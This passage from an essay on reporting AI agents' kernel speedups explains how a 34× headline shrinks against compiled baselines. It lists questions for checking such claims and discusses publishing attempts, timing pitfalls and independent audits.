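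The 34× came from a single kernel. Eager PyTorch took 6.8 milliseconds to run it, and the best of the agent's 12 programs took 0.2. Compiled PyTorch took 0.42 milliseconds, so the speedup over the stronger baseline was only 2.1×. The original headline reported a real measurement, but it described one kernel as "AI code" and used the slowest available baseline.

The longer version also lets readers check that the numbers are consistent. Even if all 40 kernels took no time, the whole model could be at most 1.22 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.82). A 1.04× speedup saves 3.8% of the model's running time, which is about a fifth of the time the kernels used to take. That is plausible for a mean kernel speedup of 1.38×. An accurate headline would be "Our agent cuts a language model's running time by 4%."

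### Questions for someone who sees only the headline

A reader who has only the headline can look for answers to these questions, in this order:

1. What became faster: one kernel, a complete program or a company's whole workload?
2. What was the baseline, and had anyone tuned it?
3. Is the number a typical result or the best one, and how many tasks did the agent fail?
4. Who checked the new program's output, and on which inputs?
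5. How long do both programs take, and can the hardware run the new one that fast?
6. What did the result cost, including failed attempts and human help?
7. Could the model have practiced on these tasks?

The first two questions come first because their answers often change the meaning of the number the most and are usually the easiest to find. Anthropic's speedup of about 52× was measured on a small training program, relative to starting code that Anthropic supplied, so the figure can't describe the training of Anthropic's own models. If an announcement includes neither answer, the headline number shows only that one program is faster than another.

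### Cost and secrecy

Most of the information needed to meet such a standard already exists, which weakens the objection that it takes too much work. A team that made 12 attempts has 12 results, and publishing them takes little extra effort if the harness stores them. Budanaz and colleagues released their benchmark and data as a single 31-megabyte file. One command uses the file to recreate every figure, table and number in their paper, without a GPU or access to a model.

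Repeated runs require the most computation, because halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many measurements. One of Budanaz and colleagues' models needed up to 32 hours for a single attempt at a kernel, and they left it out of one experiment because it required too much computation. *PERFOPT-Bench* also relies on single runs and describes its numbers as indicative rather than statistically precise. This compromise is reasonable if the claim is as modest as the evidence. Someone who shares a faster kernel with colleagues may need only a baseline, a correctness test and a few timings, but a company that cites a speedup in a decision about safety measures should provide all twelve items.

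Careless timing can also make a real speedup look false. Agarwal and colleagues wrongly retracted a speedup after timing it with a loop they wrote themselves, which left the GPU idle between runs and so lowered its clock speed.

Most items in the table reveal very little, so companies can report them even if they can't publish their internal code. They can also keep some tests private, since these lose their value once they are public, because later models may train on them. A company can disclose a kernel's share of the running time, the type of baseline and the number of attempts without showing any code. It can also run the same agent on a public program, so that outsiders can repeat at least that measurement.

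An outside audit could partly verify the internal result. The auditor could choose a random sample of attempts, read the programs, run them on new inputs and publish which items it had checked. Random selection matters because, if the company picks the attempts, the auditor may confirm every measurement and still miss that those attempts were the best of hundreds. Government tests could eventually help too. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a program that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, but the program will initially cover only models that work with both images and text.

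An audit also depends on what the company allows the auditor to see and publish. For example, Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's assessment, so readers of the public version had to rely on METR's judgment. A report of an audited speedup should therefore state what the auditor asked for, what the company refused, and who had the final say over the audit's text.
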